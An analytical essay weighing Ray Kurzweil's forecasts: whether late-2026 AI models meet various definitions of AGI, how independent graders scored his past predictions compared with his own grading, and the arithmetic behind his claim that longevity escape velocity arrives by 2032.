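Some researchers think Kurzweil's AGI forecast has already come true. In a 2026 Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current AI is generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

Their argument starts from how people judge one another. Nobody gives a colleague a decisive test of general intelligence. We infer it from conversation and then from harder things the person can do, and we don't withdraw the judgment because the colleague is bad at chess. Chen and colleagues apply the same approach to AI, with three levels of evidence. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, summarizes them:

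- The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the best models had reached the first two levels by February 2026, and that AGI does not require the third because hardly any humans reach it. The mathematical proofs of the following autumn are fair evidence that AI has now reached the third level too, in that one subject.

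In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They argue that early users of the term meant flexible competence in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, which high test scores don't establish. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the test, and the model may then perform worse when the situation changes slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that current models lack lasting goals and rely on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

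They also argue that similar behavior can come from different processes. In one of their examples, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently, a difference that a test counting only agreement would have missed.

They played down AI's mathematics as recombining known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but that description is already out of date given what AI has since proved. Their point about overconfidence is stronger, because it identifies a situation in which the difference in how machines reason leads to worse decisions. How a machine reasons matters to a forecast of its abilities only where it causes failures of this kind.

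The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, because Chen and colleagues don't claim that AI is reliable at every job, and their critics don't deny that it solves very hard problems. Kurzweil is closer to the critics on this question, since he doubted that anything in 2026 would convince people.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to announcing AGI in September 2026, when he introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about how people may one day look back on the moment. Brockman did not say that OpenAI had measured Astra against a definition of AGI and found that it passed.

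### How the best models of late 2026 measure up

Much of the announcement's force came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge, so training on a lot of text is not enough for a model to do well. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the test in March, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored under 1%.

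Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

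*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, but only with the adapter. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because they all get the same setup, but the adapted score seems fair for judging whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and the adapter gives the model a similar memory without giving it any information about the rules. The score would seem less fair if OpenAI had built in hints about the games.

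Even a perfect score is a long way from AGI. Marcus made this point about Astra, noting that ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI despite its name. The foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 contest supports him. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. That result is only loosely comparable with Astra's standard score because contest entries run under different conditions. Still, ARC Prize describes such entries as purpose-built, and a program built to win these games could score well and be useless at ordinary office work.

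The table applies each definition to the best models available at the end of 2026. Several answers are judgments because nobody has published a score for the newest models.

| Definition | Do the best models qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test of 5 to 15 minutes | Yes | Older models passed when given a persona |
| Kapor wager | Undecided | The published tests are far shorter and easier |
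| Chen and colleagues' first two levels | Yes | Strong conversation and expert-level test results |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Undecided | Well above the median on many tasks, but uneven, and weak at lasting learning |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | It requires full marks, including for long-term memory |
| OpenAI's economic definition | Probably not | Too little evidence of better work than people's across most jobs |
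| Kurzweil's 2026 standard | No | Models still fall short of ordinary employees in some fields |

No one has offered enough evidence that any system meets the economic definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from real occupations. In Epoch AI's employee test, none of six leading models met the standard for its staff, which is evidence that they don't meet this definition or Kurzweil's. The test covers only one small employer, but a system with expert ability in every field ought to pass it.

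Lasting memory may decide several of these cases. A model that could learn on the job would fill the gap in Hendrycks's profile, strengthen the case for "Competent AGI" and probably do much better at real work, even if it got no better at mathematics. An AI that won every olympiad but remembered nothing from one day to the next would leave the argument largely unchanged.

By 2029, AI could meet several definitions of AGI without meeting Kurzweil's own. The wager can't show whether it has met his, because it tests how well a machine imitates a person. A better test of his present claim would be to draw a hundred occupations at random, give the AI a month's work in each, and have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. Kurzweil would need to say beforehand whether jobs that require manual work count, and how many of the hundred the AI has to pass.

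## How much Kurzweil's past accuracy should count

Kurzweil has made hundreds of dated forecasts, and many of the dates have passed. Independent volunteers graded a set of detailed forecasts he made ten years ahead and judged about 42% of them true or mostly true. His forecasts for 2019 did worse. People who introduce him often say that 86% of his predictions have come true, but that figure comes from his own grading of the same set.

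### Where the 86% comes from

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and graded each one. He called 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% figure is the share with the top two grades, 127 out of 147.

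Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. Without these near misses, his score is 78%. Either way, the score covers only one book's forecasts for one year.

His count of the predictions also changed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and considered 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. By October he had found 39 more predictions and raised the number of partially correct ones from 3 to 17. The longer review was therefore stricter, but the change shows how much a score depends on how the grader divides sentences into separate predictions.

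For example, the book says that virtually all communication in 2009 is digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. Kurzweil counted this as two predictions and graded the first partially correct and the second correct. He also graded as correct his prediction that games would not yet have a satisfactory sense of touch. Many of the other predictions describe the spread of small wireless devices in different words, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. The 147 grades are therefore much weaker evidence than 147 independent tests would be.

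Some of the grades are generous. The book says that personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. Kurzweil graded this correct, citing products such as iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also graded as correct his prediction that at least half of all transactions would take place online. A reader in 1999 would probably have taken this to mean shopping, but Kurzweil based the grade mainly on trading in currencies, stocks and bonds.

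Other futurists also rate their own forecasts highly. *more on technological forecasting accuracy* describes one who reviewed his forecasts from the 1990s and rated 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The total, 88%, is slightly higher than Kurzweil's rating of himself.

### What independent graders found

For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh recruited nine volunteers to grade Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. They divided the forecasts into 172 statements and had the volunteers grade them in random order. This dealt with Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out a few failures and ignore the rest. Each volunteer graded at least ten statements, and one graded all 172.

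Under the instructions, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, which allowed some leeway on dates. Volunteers were also asked to consider whether the statement would have helped someone in 1999 plan for the future, not just whether it looked impressive afterwards. Of the 531 grades, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers could not classify the other 11%.

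Because of the leeway on dates, near misses explain little of the gap between 42% and 86%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as true. The volunteers may have missed some new products that Kurzweil knew about, but it is hard to believe this accounts for half of his successes.

Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% an impressive score because many of the statements were quite specific. They were much less impressed by how Kurzweil graded himself, which suggested to them that he doesn't learn enough from his mistakes. They therefore recommended giving more weight to his model of computing trends than to his personal judgment.

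Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The volunteers rated only 24% of the statements true or weakly true, and just over half strongly false. They were unanimous on five statements, rating all of them false. Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly.

An engineer who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions was harsher still, judging only 7% of them accurate. But the engineer gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil did about as well on this strict scale as others in his line of work. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mostly by betting against claims he considered foolish, so a percentage means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

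| Grader | Forecasts | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's later exercise, 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| The engineer | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not stated |

One reason for the spread is that Kurzweil puts many details into a forecast. Suppose a forecast has four details, each with an 80% chance of being right. Grading the details separately will give an average score of 80%, but a grader who requires all four to be right will pass the forecast only 41% of the time, if the details are independent. One reader who required every detail to be right gave Kurzweil between 10% and 20% for the 2009 forecasts.

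Rennie argues in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil's clearest successes often weren't original. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 French households were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages. Kurzweil was still right that such services would spread around the world, which many people in the United States doubted at the time. But predicting the spread of something already popular in one country is weaker evidence of foresight than anticipating a new invention.

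### How wording and dates change a grade

**Computer chess.** In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The prediction was easy to grade because it was clear what counted as winning, and "by 1998" allowed for an earlier win. This is probably his best-known success, but it comes from his earlier book and isn't part of the 86%.

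Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create the majority of text by dictating to a computer, although they would still use keyboards. He graded this partially correct because good dictation apps for phones had come out in December 2009, but he conceded that the majority of text was not dictated. A strict grader would call the forecast false because that was its main claim. Someone who graded the remark about keyboards separately could count one failure and one success.

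The same book predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil thus got half credit for predicting that most local roads would lack a technology that had not arrived anywhere. Allowing more time would not make the prediction much more accurate, because companies put the intelligence into cars instead of roads and launched their first driverless taxi services on local streets.

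Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. When a critic called this wildly wrong, Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building such a machine, Sequoia, which would start work in 2012. Even a three-year error in the date can mean a large error in capability when a technology improves exponentially. By Kurzweil's own account, Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the best computer of late 2010.

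Kurzweil's defense of his forecast about three-dimensional chips depends on the meaning of "commonly." He had written that such chips would be "commonly used" in 2009. In January 2010 he said that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie answered in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, citing a projection from a 2008 market survey that they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his October review, Kurzweil limited the claim about "most" chips to image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but still maintained that the forecast wasn't false.

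### Kurzweil's reply that his dates mark decades

Kurzweil argues that holding him to exact years is unfair because the book made its forecasts by decade. He says his critics claim that he is off by decades or centuries, not a few years, or that what he predicts will never happen.

He illustrates this with his bet against Mitchell Kapor. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, and he would call his own "essentially correct".

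He has a point. If most experts expected something to take a century and it took 34 years, the person who predicted 30 understood the subject better than they did. For someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI at all, that understanding should matter much more than the exact year.

But the deadline Kurzweil gave for AGI at HumanX was 2029. Under his 2010 grading rules, he could count that forecast as a success even if AGI arrived in 2033. The 86% therefore doesn't show how often he meets a deadline. His own figure for predictions that came true on time is 78%, and the volunteers' figure is lower even with two extra years allowed.

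The results for 2009 and 2019 also suggest that his accuracy falls as he looks further ahead. He made the AGI forecast in the same book, 30 years ahead. One possible explanation for his failures is that he predicts the right things but expects them about ten years too early, in which case AGI would come around 2039. Another is that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would put AGI in 2059. Progress in AI by late 2026 makes 2059 look much too late, so his record on AI is probably better than his overall average.

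### Software, hardware and biology

No one has published a careful comparison of Kurzweil's accuracy by field. One person looked for statistical patterns in the volunteers' grades for 2019 but found no clear groups of good and bad predictions. The strongest pattern explained only 14% of the variation. The discussion below therefore relies on individual examples.

Kurzweil did fairly well on software. He predicted that neural networks would do much of the world's computing in 2019, when many AI researchers still had little interest in them. He also expected that people would be using translation software in ordinary conversation by then. Both forecasts looked doubtful for years, then came true or nearly did late in the period. He was wrong that genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would be equally important.

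Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, although his forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019 was too early. He was much less accurate about what people would build with it. He expected computer circuits made from lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. He also expected people to wear about a dozen networked computers by 2009.

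Adoption is hard to forecast because people may not want what engineers can offer. For example, Kurzweil predicted that most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person. The forecast came true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Kurzweil's record in biology is the weakest of the three, and weaker than his own grades suggest. He predicted that by 2009 bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll of cancer and heart disease. He graded this correct because the US death rate from heart disease had fallen from 259.9 to 211.0 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2006, and the rate from cancer had fallen from 200.7 to 178.2 by 2007. But he credited much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he called early examples of bioengineering.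 He also wrote that the effect of the new gene-based medicines would appear in later statistics. His evidence therefore did not show that the treatments he had predicted caused the decline.

The book was also ambiguous about how large the gains would be, so Kurzweil could claim success whether the new drugs helped a little or a lot. As IEEE Spectrum points out, the book's formal forecast said only that the treatments would reduce the toll. But Kurzweil also invented a conversation in which a woman from the future tells him that most forms of cancer are no longer major killers, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

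In the 2010 review, Kurzweil also wrote that a gene therapy from United Therapeutics, where he was a board member, had cured a fatal lung disease. He said in the same sentence that it was still in human trials. Trials test whether a treatment works, so calling it a cure was at best premature.

These results favor the AGI forecast over the aging forecast. The AGI forecast is mainly about what software will be able to do, and it could come true before many people use AGI. The aging forecast depends on biology, where his record is poor. It also requires treatments to reach enough people to change life expectancy, and he has often overestimated how fast people adopt new technology. He has already postponed his date for longevity escape velocity.

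Kurzweil's model also fits medicine less well than computing. Armstrong and colleagues thought the growth of computing would have survived almost any change to history that left a technological civilization in place. But they concluded that his broader law of accelerating returns, which he also applies to evolution and to technology in general, was almost certainly wrong. Kurzweil expects medicine to speed up because it has become an information technology. Faster gene sequencing supports that for research, but the success of his computing forecasts doesn't show that treatments will follow the same curve.

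How much the record should count also depends on what other evidence there is. For AGI, tests of current models and measurements of how fast they improve are far more informative than the grade given to a forecast about dictation in 2009. For the end of aging, there is much less direct evidence of progress, so a reader has to rely more on Kurzweil's judgment, which has been least reliable in this field.

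### Whether forecasters predict what they hope to see

Kurzweil hopes to live long enough to benefit from the end of aging, so critics sometimes suspect that he chooses his dates to fit his own lifespan. The general version of this suspicion is the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just in time to benefit them.

*The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, describes how the idea began. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and found that the dates matched the years when the forecasters would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope and extended the idea to other technologies.

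Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly and a researcher collected a new set of predictions about the singularity. Half of them placed it before the forecaster's own death, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. This is weak evidence that the hope of benefiting influences the dates, because a 40-year-old who lives to 100 has 60 years left, and many people with no such hope would also choose a date within the next 60 years.

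In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether forecasters tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives, using 95 dated predictions from 1950 to 2012. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasters did follow this pattern, older ones should expect AI sooner. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested this and found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero.

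Armstrong and Sotala instead found that about a third of expert predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Non-expert predictions and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about 20 years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to check soon.

Kurzweil's AGI forecast doesn't follow that pattern, because the date was 30 years away when he made it and he hasn't changed it since. It fits the Maes–Garreau law better, since an American man of 51 in 1999 could expect to live until his late seventies and Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029. But one match doesn't prove anything about his motives, and many younger people now expect AGI by the same year.

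The suspicion is stronger for the aging forecast. A man of his age can reasonably hope to live to see both his earlier date, 2029, and his current one, 2032. The tests of the law covered only AI predictions, so they don't rule out wishful thinking about medicine. Still, a hopeful forecaster can be right, so the forecast has to be judged on the medical evidence.

### Kurzweil compared with other forecasters

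Kurzweil says that about 80% of those at a Stanford meeting in 2000 thought human-level AI would take a hundred years. This story is his main evidence that he saw what other experts missed.

Stanford did host such a meeting, a public symposium on April 1, 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The title echoes Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that supports his claim that his work prompted the meeting. The hundred years may also have come from the title, since the speakers were discussing a question about 2100. Hans Moravec, another optimist on the panel, expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Nobody seems to have published a count of the experts' opinions.

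Published forecasts make the hundred-year figure look doubtful. Only seven of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied gave a date after 2100, and experts made three of those. However, people who think AI is very far off are less likely to publish a date. Kurzweil was probably much more optimistic than most experts in 2000, but neither the 80% figure nor the hundred-year figure is reliable.

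The record of more recent forecasts is better documented. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

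This helps Kurzweil's AGI forecast more than the 86% does. Several of the company leaders expect AGI before 2029, so his deadline could hold even if they are somewhat too optimistic again. But the test covered only 18 months of unusually fast progress, when anyone optimistic by habit would have done well. Company leaders also know about unreleased models, which helps them predict next year's test scores but helps much less with a forecast that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

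## Kurzweil's case that death from aging will end after 2032

Kurzweil says that medical progress now gives people back four or five months of life expectancy for each year they live, and that this gain is growing. His aging forecast depends on the gain reaching twelve months, the threshold for longevity escape velocity, which he expects by 2032.

### Where the idea comes from

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey first used the phrase "escape velocity" in print in 2002 and explained the idea fully in *Escape Velocity* (2004). He started from the yearly risk of death, which rises by about 10% with each year of age at the ages when most people die. Suppose 75-year-olds have a 3% chance of dying within a year and 76-year-olds have a 3.3% chance. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a woman who is 75 now will still face a risk of about 3% when she is 76. Her risk stops rising,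 so her remaining life expectancy stops falling.

De Grey thought a few years' difference in age could greatly affect how long people lived. People who were already frail when the first treatments arrived might outlive their parents by only 20 to 30 years, while slightly younger people would never become frail. If the 10% decline continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Kurzweil has adopted this idea, writing in his latest book that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

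In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), de Grey argued that the treatments don't have to be perfect. He imagined one that makes 60-year-olds biologically 40. Twenty years later they are biologically 60 again, but their bodies now contain 80 years' worth of the damage the treatment can't repair. A second round of the same treatment might gain them only ten years. But by then researchers will have had 20 years to improve it. De Grey estimated that they would need to halve the unrepairable damage about every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that.

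That is a slow pace, but it starts only once a treatment exists that gives middle-aged people 20 or 30 extra years. De Grey compared this to flight, where engineers failed for centuries and then steadily improved aircraft after the Wright brothers flew. In 2004 he thought effective human treatments were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

Kurzweil's version includes no such breakthrough. He treats ordinary medical progress as an early part of the curve that leads to escape velocity. If de Grey is right about how the technology will develop, gaining a few extra months of life from better heart drugs is weak evidence of when anyone will be able to repair aging.

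### The arithmetic

Kurzweil gave the four-month figure in a 2024 TED talk, which Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes, and repeated it in 2025. By June 2026, Business Today was reporting his estimate as about five months.

To rise from four months in 2025 to twelve in 2032, the gain would have to triple in seven years, growing about 17% a year or doubling every 4.4 years. At that rate, it would be 4.7 months in 2026, 6.4 in 2028 and 8.8 in 2030, so the five months Kurzweil now gives is roughly on schedule.

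By Kurzweil's accounting, people would keep losing remaining life expectancy until 2032, for a total loss of about two years and nine months over the seven years. A man with a life expectancy of ten more years in 2025 would have a little over seven when the decline stopped. Many such men would die before 2032, because life expectancy is only an average.

Growth of 17% a year is modest by Kurzweil's standards, and he isn't assuming that medicine will improve as fast as computer chips. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 58% a year, and at that rate the gain would go from four months to twelve in less than two and a half years.

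But the 17% follows from the date he chose, and he has changed the date without changing the starting figure. In 2024 he gave the current gain as four months and predicted escape velocity in 2029, which required growth of about 25% a year. In 2025 he kept the four months but gave 2032 as the date, which lowered the required growth to 17%. If he had been extending a measured trend, he would have needed new measurements to move the date.

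### The evidence for four months

In his March 2025 talk in Barcelona, Kurzweil gave no source for the four-month figure. According to LifeArchitect's transcript, the moderator asked him why he expected escape velocity when he did. He replied, without explaining the date, that people will go on wanting to live to see tomorrow and that they can live fruitfully at any age.

The closest published statistic comes from Bostrom (2005), *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, which noted that life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by three months a year for the previous 150 years. That is close to the four-month figure, but it measures life expectancy at birth. Much of the increase came from saving infants and children, which adds nothing to the remaining years of someone who is already 70.

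The steadiness of the increase is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. The gain stayed at about three months a year throughout those 150 years, even with the arrival of antibiotics, vaccines and modern surgery. A quantity growing at 17% a year would have doubled more than 30 times over that period. Kurzweil can answer that medicine has only recently become an information technology, but then he can't use the historical record to support his growth rate.

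He also limits the claim to people who are "diligent" about their health, which makes it hard to test against national statistics. A fair test would compare people who reach the same age in different years and have equally good habits and medical care. If those who turned 70 in 2026 could expect to live four months longer than those who turned 70 in 2025, his claim about the present would be right. Diligence alone doesn't produce this kind of gain, because a change such as quitting smoking may add years to a person's life but can be made only once.

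An error in the starting figure would matter less than an error in the growth rate. If the true gain in 2025 was two months and it grew 17% a year, it would reach twelve months in about 2036. If it was one month, it would reach twelve in about 2041. If the gain isn't growing, it will never reach twelve.

The gains would also have to continue year after year. American life expectancy rose by more than a year in 2022, as deaths from COVID-19 fell, but that did not mean aging had ended.

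### How many people would still die

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of the 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that AI would help "solve aging" in five to ten years, meaning that "your risk of dying will not go up as you get older." This is de Grey's threshold, at which old people would still have the risk of dying they already have.

An 80-year-old's risk of dying is about 5% a year. If it stayed there permanently, half of today's 80-year-olds would die within about 14 years, and about a fifth would still be alive after 30. If their risk kept rising as it does now, half would die within about nine years.

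If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed constant, the young could expect to live much longer than the old. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004) compares people who don't age to radioactive atoms, which have a half-life. If the half-life is 500 years, a person who has already lived 500 years still has a 50% chance of living another 500. At a yearly risk of death of 0.1%, roughly that of a healthy 30-year-old, the half-life would be almost 700 years.

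To stop dying of aging, an 80-year-old would therefore need a risk of death about 50 times lower than today's. Even if medicine went so far beyond the threshold that this risk fell by 10% every year, it would take about 37 years to reach the level of a 30-year-old, and nearly 40% of the people who started at 80 would die in the meantime. A treatment that made old bodies young again could work much faster, but the 2032 forecast only requires twelve months of progress a year.

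Kurzweil thinks deaths from accidents will fall too. In Barcelona he predicted that self-driving cars would prevent most of the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. He expects digital backups of people's minds in the 2040s, which could be used to restore someone after a fatal accident. He accepts that it is a philosophical question whether the restored person would be the same person.

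### How the date has moved

Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman wrote two books on how to live until the breakthroughs arrive, *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) and *Transcend* (2009). A reader's review on LibraryThing quotes *Transcend* as predicting that "in less than 2 decades" medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy each year, which puts escape velocity before 2029. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the immediate goal as surviving the next 20 or so years.

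In an interview from about 2013, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, Kurzweil put the same point 15 years away. Around 2022, in StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*, he said people who were in touch with the technology would get there by 2029. He told the host that when his 98-year-old aunt heard this date, she asked whether he could make it a little faster, and she died a couple of months later.

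| When he said it | Where | Date for escape velocity | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Transcend* | Before 2029 | Under 20 |
| About 2013 | Interview | About 2028 | 15 |
| About 2022 | StarTalk | 2029 | 7 |
| March 2024 | South by Southwest festival | 2029 | 5 |
| June 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Around 2030 | 6 |
| March 2025 | Barcelona | Around 2032 | 7 |
| April 2026 | HumanX | 2032 | 6 |

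Kurzweil's date hardly moved for about 15 years, which is a better record than that of forecasts that always put the event 20 years away. He moved it from 2029 to 2032 when the deadline was close enough to check. Three years is a small revision, but it lengthened the wait from five years in March 2024 to seven in March 2025. He has kept to 2032 since then, and Zеркало.az's *Прогноз* (2026) reported the same date in October.

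According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. That forecast failed, since nothing available in 2024 could do this.

The 2024 book also separates reaching escape velocity from overcoming aging, which the HumanX report treats as one event. In an extract that Fortune published as *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil writes that the most diligent and informed people will reach escape velocity around 2030. He says the discoveries of the 2020s will not be enough to cure aging on their own, and he expects medicine to largely overcome disease and aging only "by the end of the 2030s."

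On this account, from 2032 some people will stop losing remaining life expectancy as they age, and aging will be defeated up to seven years later. The HumanX claim that people stop dying of aging "after" 2032 is consistent with this, since 2039 is also after 2032, but a listener would probably expect the change in 2033.

The book's timetable also concerns the people who get treatment first. In his October 2025 lecture, described in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil said the advances would start with those most diligent about their health. When critics object that only the rich will be able to afford the treatments, he points to mobile phones, which were a luxury 30 years ago and now number in the billions. If treatments for aging spread as slowly as phones did, most people would still be dying of old age well after the 2030s.

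### The treatments he expects

Kurzweil expects AI to speed up the search for drugs by testing billions of possible molecules on a computer. His favorite example is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which he says the company designed in two days with the help of AI. He also cites Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By his count, scientists had worked out about 170,000 shapes before AlphaFold 2 predicted more than 200 million.

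Both are real advances in early-stage research, but Moderna still needed about 11 months to test the vaccine and get emergency authorization. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that sticks to it, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient or what else the molecule will do in the body.

The 2032 date therefore depends heavily on what Kurzweil calls digital trials. He writes that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce "some key safety and efficacy data in hours" instead of years. He acknowledges that a simulation could miss something and pass a harmful drug as safe. But he argues that simulated trials could include far more patients than real trials, with many combinations of illnesses, and that faster approval would save lives. He expects regulators to resist at first and then give way because the technology works.

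At MIT, Kurzweil predicted that digital trials would replace human ones. In the more recent interview that Zеркало.az describes, he made the weaker claim that computer models would screen a huge number of treatments before the most promising go into clinical trials. That is much easier to believe, but it still requires human trials, the slowest step. A treatment has to be in use by 2032 to add anything to life expectancy that year, so any drug that needs a long human trial would have to be nearly ready now.

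Aging is also especially hard to simulate. To trust a simulator's prediction about the next 20 years of someone's life, researchers would have to compare earlier predictions with what happened to real people. Old medical records can provide some of that evidence for existing drugs, but there are none for a treatment that works in a new way.

Kurzweil expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s, tiny machines that would travel in the blood, destroy pathogens and adjust levels of hormones, nutrients, oxygen and waste. He reasons that most major organs work by adding substances to the blood or removing them, so machines that did the same could support or replace failing organs. He also argues that evolution did little to protect people from cancer and dementia because most of our ancestors died young, and that engineers could supply the missing protection.

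Kurzweil's point about organs excludes the heart and the brain, whose failure kills a large share of old people. The technology is also at a very early stage. Even the magnetically steered particles that Subsense is testing on mice are far simpler than the machines he describes.

Kurzweil also gives more modest examples from his own health. He has diabetes and now wears a device that measures his glucose and releases insulin as a pancreas would. He also takes Repatha, a cholesterol drug, and says it has lowered his LDL, the harmful kind, to 10. He concludes that he has no plaque in his arteries and no longer needs to worry about heart disease. Very low LDL reduces the risk, but a cholesterol test can't show that the arteries are clear.

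Devices and drugs like these have probably extended his life. But they treat particular diseases, and someone whose diabetes and cholesterol are under control still grows older. Gefen (2026) similarly writes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that although some researchers in the field are trying to reset damaged cells to a younger state, most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early trials, and much of it aims at specific diseases.

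### Who agrees with him

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most prominent recent statement on Kurzweil's side. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that in November he predicted "real significant strides" in biology and curing diseases within 12 to 18 months, which people can check in the spring of 2028. He also spoke of death becoming a choice and said, "All of this is possible." He gave no date for that, so the remark gives Kurzweil's date little support.

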